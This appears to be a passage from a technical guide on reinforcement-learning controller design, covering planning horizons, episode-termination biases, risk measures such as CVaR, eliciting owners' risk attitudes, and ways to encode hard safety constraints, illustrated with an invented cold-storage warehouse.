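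To carry out the original plan, the controller needs to track how much time has passed since the plan was made. Moghimi and colleagues do this by letting the policy depend on time. They compared their method in 50 Atari games with an earlier one that uses the same hyperbolic discounting but restarts the discounting at every step. They report that their method scored higher in 39 of the games, with a median gain of 18%. It also kept a considerable advantage over a version that had the time as an input but still restarted the discounting. Each game had only three training runs, and Atari scores can't show which kind of discounting a warehouse owner would want.

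The effect of changing the discount function also depends on the planner's attitude to risk, so an engineer can't assume it will be the same under another risk measure. In a small grid with six possible destinations, Moghimi and colleagues combined two discount functions with three attitudes to risk, and each of the six combinations had a different best destination. Switching from constant to hyperbolic discounting moved the best destination nearer for a planner interested only in the average payoff, but farther away for the two cautious planners.

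### The length of a training episode

Training usually consists of many episodes, each starting from a new state and stopping after a fixed time. Sometimes the process really ends then, as a delivery shift might. In other cases, the limit only gives the controller a wider variety of starting states. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows what happens when training software does not distinguish between these cases.

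In their simplest example, the controller can wait for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every later step. If the episode has a fixed end, the best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before any penalties begin. They saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forwards. When the controller received the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw the robot forwards in the last moments to gain distance. The robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued.

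Suppose the invented warehouse's controller trains on one-week episodes, each starting with a new compressor. The failure at 1,000 hours never happens in training, so no value of γ can make the controller avoid it. Towards the end of each week, the best policy also lets the store warm up, because the electricity needed to cool it again would be used after the episode ends.

Hiding the time from the controller does not solve this. As Pardo and colleagues explain, the end of the episode then looks like a random event that could happen at any step. If the chance is about 1 in 168 each hour, this is roughly equivalent to multiplying γ by 167/168. At γ = 0.9999, that cuts the effective horizon from 10,000 hours to about 165. This is an approximation, since the apparent chance of stopping in a given state depends on how often the controller is in that state.

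The remedy for a process that continues is to add an estimate of what the last state is worth, a technique called bootstrapping:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\gamma^{k}r_{t+k}+\gamma^{m}V(s_{t+m})\right]$$

Here *m* is the number of steps left before the time limit. The sum is the return up to that limit, and the last term is the discounted estimate of the return after it. A warm store gets a lower estimate than a cold one, so the controller gains nothing by putting off the cooling. With this correction, Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot on episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the same treatment of time limits raised the total reward of simulated walking robots by about 10% to 20%.

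The estimate's accuracy depends on what the controller experienced in training. If no training episode includes a worn compressor, the controller has no sound basis for valuing one, so the engineers should start some episodes with a compressor close to failure.

### The rule that ends an episode

An episode can also end because of something that happens in it. In the invented warehouse, the obvious rule for a programmer to write is to stop the simulation when the stock spoils. Every reward in this warehouse is negative, so the zero rewards after that point are the best available.

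Suppose cooling costs $100 an hour. At γ = 0.99, running the store forever has a discounted cost of $10,000. Five hours at −11 °C cost $4,000 in penalties and end the episode, so the best policy is to spoil the stock. Adding the missing $400,000 for spoilage corrects this. If the engineers then raise γ to 0.9999 to protect the compressor, the discounted cost of running the store rises to $1,000,000, and spoiling the stock is cheaper again. In reality, the owner would restock the warehouse and keep paying for electricity.

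*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. It also describes the reverse, survival bias, in which rewards are always positive and the controller avoids finishing a task to keep collecting them. Both arise because the reward is implicitly zero after the episode ends. One remedy is to give the final state its own reward. A simpler one for the warehouse is to let the simulation continue, with the spoilage charge and the cost of restocking included.

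*DERAIL* (2020) includes two tests for this fault in algorithms that learn from demonstrations. The controller can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one test and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the −1 test and badly in the +1 test, so engineers who ran only the −1 test could mistake the bias for skill.

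Reviewers can easily miss these settings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking and running, finds that the handling of episode endings has an important effect on the final policy, but that researchers often overlook it or don't document it.

### What a longer horizon changed at Spotify

The best measured example comes from podcast recommendations. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) compared two ways of choosing a podcast for the Spotify home screen. The existing policy picked the show the user was most likely to play straight away. The new one multiplied that probability by one plus the number of days, out of the next 60, on which the user was expected to return to the show. Both used the same short-term predictions, so they differed only in how much they valued later listening.

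The researchers randomly assigned users in twelve markets to the policies, gave each user one recommendation, and followed their listening for 60 days. The long-term policy increased average listening time from the recommendations by 81% among affected users. Maystre and colleagues explain that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to, so the two policies recommend different shows.

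This is the company's own study, and the outcome it reports, listening over 60 days, is also what the new policy was designed to increase. It is strong evidence that changing the horizon can change a working system's behaviour, but weaker evidence that listeners were better off. The researchers chose 60 days partly because it was long enough for a habit to show and short enough to measure. They considered a discount factor of 59/60 per day, which has an effective horizon of 60 days, but used a fixed period without discounting. They note that two earlier recommendation systems used discount factors of 0.4 and 0.9 per recommendation. Those correspond to effective horizons of fewer than two recommendations and of ten.

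Learning also takes longer with a longer horizon, because the full result of a recommendation arrives only after two months. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a later test in which the long-term method was the baseline and the new policy used early listening data to estimate the two-month result sooner.

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) extended the horizon of a video recommender at Pinterest from one recommendation to a whole session. The new policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. However, the session ends when the user leaves, so if most further viewing earns a positive reward, the policy gains by delaying the user's departure. This is the survival bias described above. The horizon also excludes any regret the user feels after the session.

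Extending the horizon doesn't always help. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) varied γ from 0 to 0.99 on standard collections of user reviews, and total reward gradually fell as γ rose, probably because recommendations in those collections have hardly any lasting effect, so weighting the future more heavily adds only noise. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) tested γ from 0.5 to 0.999 and settled on 0.99. Results improved as γ increased but could get worse when it was too large.

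### Why engineers may train on a shorter horizon

An engineer can accept the owner's long horizon and still have a good reason to train with a short one. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the evaluation horizon, which is set by the problem and can't be changed, from the planning horizon, which the engineer may choose. They show that when a controller plans with a model estimated from limited data, a shorter planning horizon can produce a policy that does better over the full evaluation horizon.

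The reason is overfitting. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so the best policy is the same whatever the model predicts about later states (barring ties). As γ rises, more policies could turn out to be best, depending on those predictions. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number can grow from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With so many candidates, errors in the model can easily make a bad one look best. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ instead of the true γ_eval and a perfect model is at most:

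$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_{\gamma}|}{\delta}}$$

*R*_max is the largest reward, *n* is the number of observations for each state and action, |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be best at that γ. The first term is the loss from looking less far ahead, and it disappears when γ equals γ_eval. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows with γ but shrinks with more data. The best γ therefore tends to be an intermediate value that rises as data accumulate. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern in 1,000 randomly generated problems.

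The result doesn't make every short horizon safe. If the invented warehouse's owner evaluates at γ_eval = 0.9999 and the engineers train at 0.99, the first term alone is 9,900 times *R*_max. No policy can be worth more than 10,000 times *R*_max, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. A short planning horizon works well when good early results usually lead to good later ones, which isn't true of the worn-out compressor.

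Some methods set the horizon automatically. Wang and colleagues train a network that sets γ between 0.9 and 0.999 according to the current state, and report that it beat a fixed γ in a four-week live test of a recommender at JD Logistics. They also found that a network trained to reduce the error in the controller's own predictions can do so by lowering γ, which makes those predictions depend less on the future. In three test environments, one method trained this way drove the average γ to 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, which is an effective horizon of ten steps.

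Engineers should judge the finished policy over the owner's horizon, whatever horizon they use in training. Jiang and colleagues do this by always measuring loss at γ_eval. For the invented warehouse, the engineers would run the trained controller for at least 10,000 hours in a simulation that includes compressor wear, add up every cost at the owner's discount rate, and compare the total with that of the old thermostat rules. If the compressor breaks at hour 1,000, they can lengthen the training horizon or charge the controller for wear as it occurs. Spotify takes the second approach when it credits a recommendation immediately with the listening it is likely to lead to.

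### What to ask the owners

Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues observe in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (2022) that researchers in the lab commonly adjust the horizon until the behaviour looks right. They argue that in a working system, this choice also determines which burdens fall on other people. It is therefore better to ask the owners about the horizon before training starts, in terms of dates and consequences instead of discount factors.

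The owners should say how late a consequence can arrive and still count. The quality manager at the invented warehouse may think in hours, because stock spoils quickly, while the operations manager may think in financial years. A horizon long enough to include effects on the compressor also covers the stock, but a shorter one chosen for the stock could miss those effects. The owners should also say whether there is a real end date, such as the end of a lease, and what condition the building and equipment must be in by then.

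A longer horizon can create problems of its own. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car. If its horizon is too short, it may brake hard just before every stop sign, which wears out the brakes and alarms other drivers. If the horizon is too long, it may drive very slowly to save fuel or prepare for congestion miles ahead, and provoke the drivers behind it. The paper also warns that a longer horizon needs information from more of the people and organisations around the system, some of whom may not have agreed to share it for that purpose.

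The owners should then identify who bears the consequences that fall beyond the horizon. If the operations manager's target covers one financial year, the cost of a compressor that fails a month after that year ends falls on the next year's budget, and perhaps on a different manager. In the car example, the other drivers bear the consequences of a horizon they had no part in choosing. Gilbert and colleagues want designers to document the horizon and the alternatives they rejected. The record should state the horizon in hours or months, so that a later change to the time step can't shorten it unnoticed.

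## How the risk measure changes what the controller will gamble

Suppose the engineers at the invented warehouse now charge the controller for spoiled stock and give it a long horizon, and training produces two policies. Policy A keeps the store well below the limit and always costs $1,000 a week. Policy B runs it close to the limit and costs $600 a week with probability 0.999, but with probability 0.001 the stock spoils and the week costs $400,000.

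Policy B costs $999.40 a week on average, so a controller that minimises the average picks B and risks the stock every week to save 60 cents. The prices are right and the horizon is long enough, so if the owners object, they are objecting to the use of the average, which is only one of several possible risk measures.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover the costs the robot might cause. The risk measure is the agency's rule for setting the deposit. A relaxed agency asks for the average cost, and a very cautious one asks for the highest possible cost.

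### Five risk measures

In these formulas, *Z* is the uncertain cost. The expected value multiplies each possible cost *z*ᵢ by its probability *p*ᵢ and adds up the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]=\sum_i p_i z_i$$

It ignores the spread, so policy B and a certain bill of $999.40 get the same score.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the cost has at most a probability α of exceeding:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min\{z: P(Z>z)\le\alpha\}$$

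With α = 0.01, usually called the 99% VaR, policy B scores $600, because the chance of a higher cost is only 0.1%. VaR ignores how bad the outcomes beyond that point are. If losing the stock cost $40 million, B would still score $600. (A ceiling on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, which belongs with the hard constraints.)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases:

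$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\min_{z}\left\{z+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-z,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

For policy B and the worst 1%, the minimum is at *z* = $600, which gives 600 + 100 × 0.001 × 399,400 = $40,540. The worst 1% of weeks consists of the 0.1% in which the stock spoils and another 0.9% that cost $600. Differences among the other 99% don't affect CVaR.

A common shortcut is to average all costs at or above the VaR. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the reward version of this formula for costs that vary continuously. Policy B has only two possible costs, both at or above $600, so the shortcut returns their plain average of $999.40 and the measure is no longer cautious.

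The entropic measure applies an exponential to each cost before averaging, so large costs count for more:

$$\rho_{\beta}(Z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta Z}\right]$$

A higher β means more caution. With β = 1/100,000 per dollar, B scores about $5,790. This measure counts every outcome, but the largest costs soon dominate it. Switching from dollars to cents can also change the decision unless the engineers rescale β.

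The worst case is the highest cost that can occur, however unlikely. For B, it is $400,000. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. In a realistic model, a long power cut could spoil the stock under policy A too, so the worst case might not distinguish the two policies.

Some engineers measure risk as the average cost plus a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone show how this can go wrong. One option costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely situations, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same situations. The first option never costs more than the second, but with a multiple of 1 it gets the worse score, 3.75 against 3.44, because its costs vary more.

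They propose six conditions to rule out such choices. Four of them define a coherent risk measure: an option that never costs more than another must not score higher, adding a fixed cost adds that amount to the score, doubling every cost doubles the score, and two risks together must not score higher than the sum of their separate scores. The average, CVaR and the worst case meet all six conditions, while VaR fails the condition on combined risks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced VaR with CVaR in its 2014 guidelines on market risk.

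The owners still have to choose α when they use CVaR. If policy A cost $5,000 a week, A would have the lower CVaR over the worst 5% of cases ($8,588 for B), but B would have the lower CVaR over the worst 10% ($4,594 for B).

### Weeks, years and fleets

The period matters as much as the formula. Over 52 weeks, policy B has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5%, of spoiling the stock at least once. If the weeks are independent and the owner restocks after each loss, the scores are:

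| Measure | A, one week | B, one week | A, one year | B, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | $1,000 | $999.40 | $52,000 | $51,969 |
| 99% VaR | $1,000 | $600 | $52,000 | $430,600 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | $1,000 | $40,540 | $52,000 | about $482,700 |
| Entropic, β = 1/100,000 | $1,000 | $5,790 | $52,000 | about $301,000 |
| Worst case | $1,000 | $400,000 | $52,000 | $20.8 million |

Under the 99% VaR, B is better over a week and A is better over a year, because B's chance of a loss over a year is 5%, more than the 1% that VaR leaves out. Engineers can also apply a risk measure to each step of the process. B's chance of spoiling the stock in any one hour is about 1 in 168,000, which even a 99.999% VaR leaves out. An owner who asks for "99% safety" therefore also has to specify the period.

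An owner with several warehouses can measure risk across all of them. If ten independent warehouses run policy B, their combined 99% VaR for a week is $6,000. With an eleventh, the chance of at least one loss rises just above 1%, and the combined VaR jumps to $406,000, even though the eleven separate VaRs add up to only $6,600. Majumdar and Pavone object to this failure on combined risks.

The weekly CVaR for the eleven warehouses is about $408,000 if their losses are independent, and about $446,000 if one cause always spoils all the stock at once. Eleven copies of the same learned controller share the same faults, so the owner shouldn't assume independence.

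### Why a controller may abandon its own plan

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example that can be translated into warehouse costs. On Monday there is a 90% chance of a mild week, which costs $1,000, and a 10% chance of a heat wave. In a heat wave, full cooling costs $3,000, while light cooling has a 90% chance of costing $2,000 and a 10% chance of costing $5,000. The controller minimises CVaR over the worst 10% of cases.

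On Monday, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those with a heat wave. Light cooling costs $2,300 on average in a heat wave, less than the $3,000 for full cooling, so the controller plans to use light cooling. If the heat wave arrives, the controller recalculates CVaR from that point. The worst 10% now contains only the $5,000 outcome, so the controller switches to full cooling, even though its original plan already accounted for the heat wave.

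This is called time inconsistency, and hyperbolic discounting can also cause it. Here it happens because adding the same 90% chance of a mild week to both options reverses the choice between them, which violates the independence condition in Bowling and colleagues' theorem. An ordinary reward, averaged in the usual way, therefore can't always reproduce a preference for low CVaR.

One remedy is to hold the controller to Monday's plan. Gagne and Dayan describe how it can do this by changing α as events unfold. In this example, α rises from 10% to 100% when the heat wave arrives, so the controller minimises the plain average from then on. A manager who checked on it during the heat wave would see no caution, even though it would be following Monday's cautious plan.

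The controller needs some memory to follow such a plan. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) adds a running record of past rewards, called stock, to the state, and shows that a policy using both can minimise the CVaR of the whole run. Other methods track the current level of caution instead. Godbout and Durand prove that, in some problems, this second approach cannot produce a single policy that is best for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest, so the owners should choose α before training.

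The other remedy is a nested measure, which applies a risk measure at every step:

$$\rho_0\Big(Z_1+\rho_1\big(Z_2+\rho_2(Z_3+\cdots)\big)\Big)$$

The calculation starts at the last step, replaces the uncertain cost there with its risk score, and treats that score as a cost at the step before. In the heat-wave example, light cooling scores $5,000 and full cooling $3,000. The controller therefore plans full cooling on Monday and keeps to it.

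But the resulting number is hard to interpret. If policy B runs for a year and the weeks are independent, nesting the weekly CVaR gives 52 × $40,540, or about $2.1 million. That is more than the cost of losing the stock five times in one year, an event with a probability of about 1 in 400 million. An owner who asked for protection against the worst 1% of years would not recognise this figure as a measure of that risk. Gagne and Dayan show a nested controller accepting a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

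Majumdar and Pavone recommend nested measures for decisions in sequence but acknowledge this drawback. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, raise the further objection that a controller that never stops learning must be able to revise its ranking of which option is riskier, and time consistency rules that out.

Shapiro and Li (2026) explain why the choice is hard to avoid in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*. Among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the costs, only the average and the worst case can be split into nested steps of the same kind without changing the total score. Without discounting, the entropic measure can also be split exactly, but it isn't coherent. For a single warehouse, CVaR over a whole year is probably the better choice because the owners can check what it means, provided the controller has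 enough memory to carry out its plan.

### Chance and ignorance

So far, we have treated the 0.001 as a known probability. In practice the engineers have to estimate it, so the owners face two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process, so even with a perfect model they couldn't predict which week the stock will spoil. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, such as whether the probability is 0.001 or 0.01. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

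Suppose the invented warehouse has records of 200 weeks near the limit, with no spoiled stock. A model that uses the observed spoilage rate sets the probability of spoilage at zero, so all five measures, including the worst case, score policy B at $600. But the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.5% a week, and at that rate B would cost about $6,500 a week on average. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take more than 57 years of records with no spoilage.

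CVaR protects against some of this ignorance. Equivalently, CVaR is the highest average cost an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, while keeping the total probability at 1. For policy B and α = 0.01, the adversary raises the chance of spoilage from 0.1% to 10%, which gives the same $40,540. A controller that minimises CVaR at this α therefore allows for the estimate being up to a hundred times too low. But as Godbout and Durand observe, multiplying has no effect on an event whose estimated probability is zero.

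*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows the problem in a simulated driving task. A short route scores better on average than a safe detour, but the car crashes on about 27% of drives that take it. The controller plans from a fixed dataset that may contain few observations of the hazard. A controller that minimised CVaR but relied on its best estimate of the probabilities was unsafe while it had too little data on the hazard. Another, which used a set of plausible probabilities, avoided the short route throughout.

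The penalty in the chiller plants, which lowered an action's score when the neural networks disagreed, handled ignorance similarly but did not account for chance. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) treats the unknown transition probabilities as random and applies a risk measure to the result. It also identifies which measures allow the usual step-by-step planning methods.

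Estimation error also affects the choice between VaR and CVaR. Shapiro and Li show that an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough loss can change CVaR by any amount while hardly changing VaR. This makes VaR easier to estimate, but only because it leaves out the loss the owner is worried about.

### Finding out an owner's attitude to risk

Most owners couldn't name a value for α or β, but they can say what guaranteed cost they would accept to avoid a gamble. (They could instead give the odds at which a gamble and a safe option are equally good. This indifference point is also useful for checking the reward.) Suppose the quality manager at the invented warehouse would pay up to $5,000 a week to avoid policy B. That answer fits equally well with CVaR over the worst 9% of cases and with the entropic measure at a β of about 1/106,000.

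A second question can distinguish the two rules. If losing the stock cost $1.6 million at the same odds, how much would the manager pay each week to avoid the risk? The CVaR rule implies about $18,200, and the entropic rule about $870,000. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) make the same objection to the entropic measure in general in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, which is that a little caution about moderate costs turns into extreme caution about large ones.

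Their own method infers a person's attitude to risk from behaviour. Ten people in a driving simulator followed another car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead did nothing, sped up, slowed down or changed lanes, with probabilities the drivers didn't know. The researchers fitted a model to one minute of each person's driving and tested it on another minute.

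Allowing for attitudes to risk reduced the error in predicting following distance for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22%. The error fell most for the most cautious drivers. One of them drove as if the probability of the car ahead slowing down were between 0.5 and 0.85, when it was actually 0.3. That driver may have disliked the risk of a crash or may have misjudged the odds, and driving data alone can't show which. The difference matters for a warehouse because the engineers should respect the owner's attitude to risk but correct a false belief about the compressor.

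*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) speeds up this kind of inference by choosing situations likely to reveal the limits of an expert's caution. Caution also varies widely between people. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed 792 people's choices in a two-stage reward game and found that, for 40% of the people, a CVaR model fitted better than the plain average. Many of those people behaved as if only the worst fifth of outcomes, or less, mattered.

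People's attitudes to risk also depend on whether they know the odds. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins the $10. Questions with exact probabilities may therefore not show how an owner feels about a controller whose failure rate nobody knows.

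Stated choices also depend on framing. Suppose one repair costs $500 for certain, and another has even odds of costing nothing or $1,000. Prospect theory, a model of how people actually choose, treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. With the parameters Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated, it predicts that someone who sees these amounts as losses will take the gamble. If the same person starts with a $1,000 repair budget and sees whatever is left over as a gain, it predicts they will choose the $500 repair, even though the costs haven't changed.

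Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested a learner that infers a reward from such choices by assuming that people weigh outcomes by their true probabilities. It recovered a worse reward than a learner that allowed for prospect theory, probably because it treated caution as a difference in what people valued. When the choices did follow true probabilities, the learner that assumed this did better. All the users were simulated, and the researchers leave tests with people to future work.

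Even a model that accurately predicts an owner's choices may not capture what the owner intends. In prospect theory with those parameters, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss is weighted as if it were more than 2%. An owner might stand by a strong dislike of losses but want to correct an exaggerated probability. It helps to ask about the same gamble both as a cost and as a saving, and to give its probability both per week and per year. If the answers conflict, the engineers should show the owner the conflict and ask for a decision rather than average the answers.

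User studies that elicit a risk measure for a learned controller are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. In *CRED* (2026), 25 people chose between pairs of robot routes, not between gambles with stated odds. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) asked people how much control they wanted over household robots. For fetching medicine, or preparing a snack for a child with allergies, their overwhelming first choice was a robot they controlled themselves. That is evidence about who should decide when the stakes are high, but an engineer can't use it to decide whether to protect a warehouse against the worst 1% of years or the worst 10%.

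## Hard constraints and how to audit them

The quality manager at the invented warehouse may refuse to name an acceptable probability of losing the stock. The engineers are then told that the store must never spend more than 4 hours in a row above −15 °C. No training method accepts "never" as an input, so an engineer has to turn the rule into code. There are at least six common ways to do this, and they guarantee very different things.

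### What "never" becomes in code

The simplest form of constraint is a penalty, such as the $200 per degree-hour. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the controller will stay within the limit, because the controller will breach it whenever that saves more than the penalty.

Engineers can instead put a ceiling on an average. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost *c*, separate from the reward, and a ceiling *d* on its expected total:

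$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c_t\right]\le d$$

A common way to solve it is to move the ceiling into the objective at a price λ, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Training alternates between improving the policy with the penalty weight λ held fixed and adjusting λ. It raises λ when the average cost is above *d* and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average cost is below *d*. This turns the constraint back into a penalty, but with a weight found by the training procedure.

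Suppose the owners of the invented warehouse accept the wording "on average at most one hour a week above −15 °C". This permits one 50-hour excursion in 50 weeks, which would spoil the stock. Like the degree-hour penalty, this limit ignores how many warm hours come in a row.

Training can find such loopholes. Suppose one policy keeps the store cold for $1,000 a week, and another costs $700 but lets the store stay above the line for five hours in a row each week. Under the original reward, which leaves out the value of the stock, the cheapest way to meet the ceiling is to pick a policy at random each week, with a one-in-five chance of the warm one. This averages exactly one warm hour and $940 a week, but the stock spoils about ten times a year. The price λ settles at $60 per warm hour, where the two policies cost the same once that charge is included.

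As with the reward, the fix is to use the count of consecutive warm hours. If *c* is 1 only when that count passes four, and *d* is zero, the constraint rules out spoilage in the simulated warehouse. But when spoilage is rare, training again has little data from which to learn the constraint's penalty weight.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) says that two well-known methods of this type, Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian, bound the probability of a breach. They bound an expected cost, which equals that probability only if a run with a breach costs 1 and any other run costs 0. The bound also depends on the simulator or data used in training, and the policy can break the limit often while λ is still settling.

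A chance constraint directly limits the probability of a breach, for example by requiring at most a 1% chance of spoiled stock in a year. It is a ceiling on value at risk, so it needs a stated period and, unlike a ceiling on CVaR, doesn't account for the size of a breach. The engineers can turn the yearly limit into hourly ones by allowing each of the 8,760 hours at most a 1-in-876,000 chance of causing the loss.

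The constraint that sounds strictest is a limit at every step. Whether it can be guaranteed depends on whether it applies to actions or states. Software can check an action before sending it, so Luo and colleagues could guarantee their limits on actions. Their limits on sensor readings applied to future readings, which had to be predicted. Ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes, and the software allowed a safety margin of one standard deviation of the ten predictions. The limits on readings therefore held only as far as the predictions were right.

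A process can also be within every limit now but already certain to break one later. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, describe an aircraft that is still at the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. Engineers therefore define a smaller safe set, containing only states from which some available sequence of actions keeps the process within every limit from then on. If a fault leaves the invented store needing six hours to recover, a breach of the four-hour rule is already certain in the first warm hour.

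Temporal logic is a notation for rules about time. In signal temporal logic (STL), G means "always" and F means "at some point", each within a stated interval. With hourly readings of the temperature *T*, the quality manager's rule becomes:

$$G_{[0,N]}\,F_{[0,4]}\,(T\le -15)$$

At every hour up to *N*, at least one of the five readings starting at that hour must be at or below −15 °C, so five readings in a row above −15 °C break the rule. The formula only states the rule. A program can check finished runs against it, or a planner can enforce it by searching only among runs that satisfy it.

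The last form is a filter, also called a shield or run-time assurance, which sits between the controller and the equipment and changes unsafe actions. Hobbs and colleagues plan to use one with a neural-network autopilot that flies in formation. It sends the permitted action closest to the one the autopilot proposes:

$$u_{\text{act}}=\arg\min_{u}\|u_{\text{des}}-u\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h_i(x,u)+\alpha\big(h_i(x)\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } i$$

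Here *u*_des is the proposed action and *h*ᵢ(*x*) is the distance from limit *i*. The condition caps how fast the system may approach each limit, and α makes the cap tighter as the distance shrinks. For the invented store, let *h* be the number of degrees below −15 °C and α be half of *h* per hour. At −17 °C the store may warm by at most 1 degree an hour, and at −15.2 °C by at most 0.1. This keeps the store below −15 °C at all times, which is stricter than the four-hour rule. It works only if the engineers' model of the store is right and there is enough cooling power, so it can't help when the compressor has failed.

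Other filters switch to a prepared safe manoeuvre and then hand control back, either at once or when the process meets a set condition. A filter can also protect real equipment during training. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) argues for limits that hold at any time in any training episode, because the danger of overheating a data centre is greatest when a controller first starts exploring. It uses the existing rule-based controller as the reference for safe behaviour.

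*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a controller that first imitated existing operation and then had its unsafe actions corrected. It broke temperature limits far less than one trained with reward shaping, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from imitation and how much from correction. Senczyszyn and colleagues caution that shields work for known hazards but are less effective against behaviour nobody anticipated.

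| Form of "never" | While training on the real process | In use | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Nothing | Nothing | – |
| Limit on an average | Nothing until the price settles | The average over many runs | The training model |
| Chance constraint | Usually nothing | The probability over a stated period | The estimated probabilities |
| Limit on each action | Every step | Every step | The checking software |
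| Limit on each state | Every step, if predictions are right | Every step, if predictions are right | The prediction model |
| Temporal-logic formula | Depends on the enforcement method | Depends on the enforcement method | The formula and the method |
| Filter | Every step | Every step | The equipment model, the sensors and enough power to act |

### Why owners can't approve a formula by reading it

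A formula is exact, so in principle the owners could check it against their intent by reading it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, found 25 papers claiming that people can interpret such formulas, but none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, 13 of whom they classed as familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify systems. Each person saw 30 layouts of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, with STL rules for the blue team's robots. They had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would keep the robots out of harm and win, whether some plan that followed them could lose, or whether no plan could follow them. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who approved every one would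 have been right about 50% of the time.

People tended to err by approving rules. They judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but were wrong about most of the rules that let the blue team lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

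In the follow-up by Hurley and colleagues, 55 people judged similar rules with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Two groups used a teaching method called active learning, which required them to draw three winning example runs before approving a rule set, or one losing run before rejecting it. One of these groups also had software that rejected runs that broke the rules. The groups that drew runs scored 66% without this feedback and 67% with it, while a control group that drew nothing scored 62%. The differences were not significant, and drawing runs roughly doubled the time people took. The scores exclude eight people who gave up.

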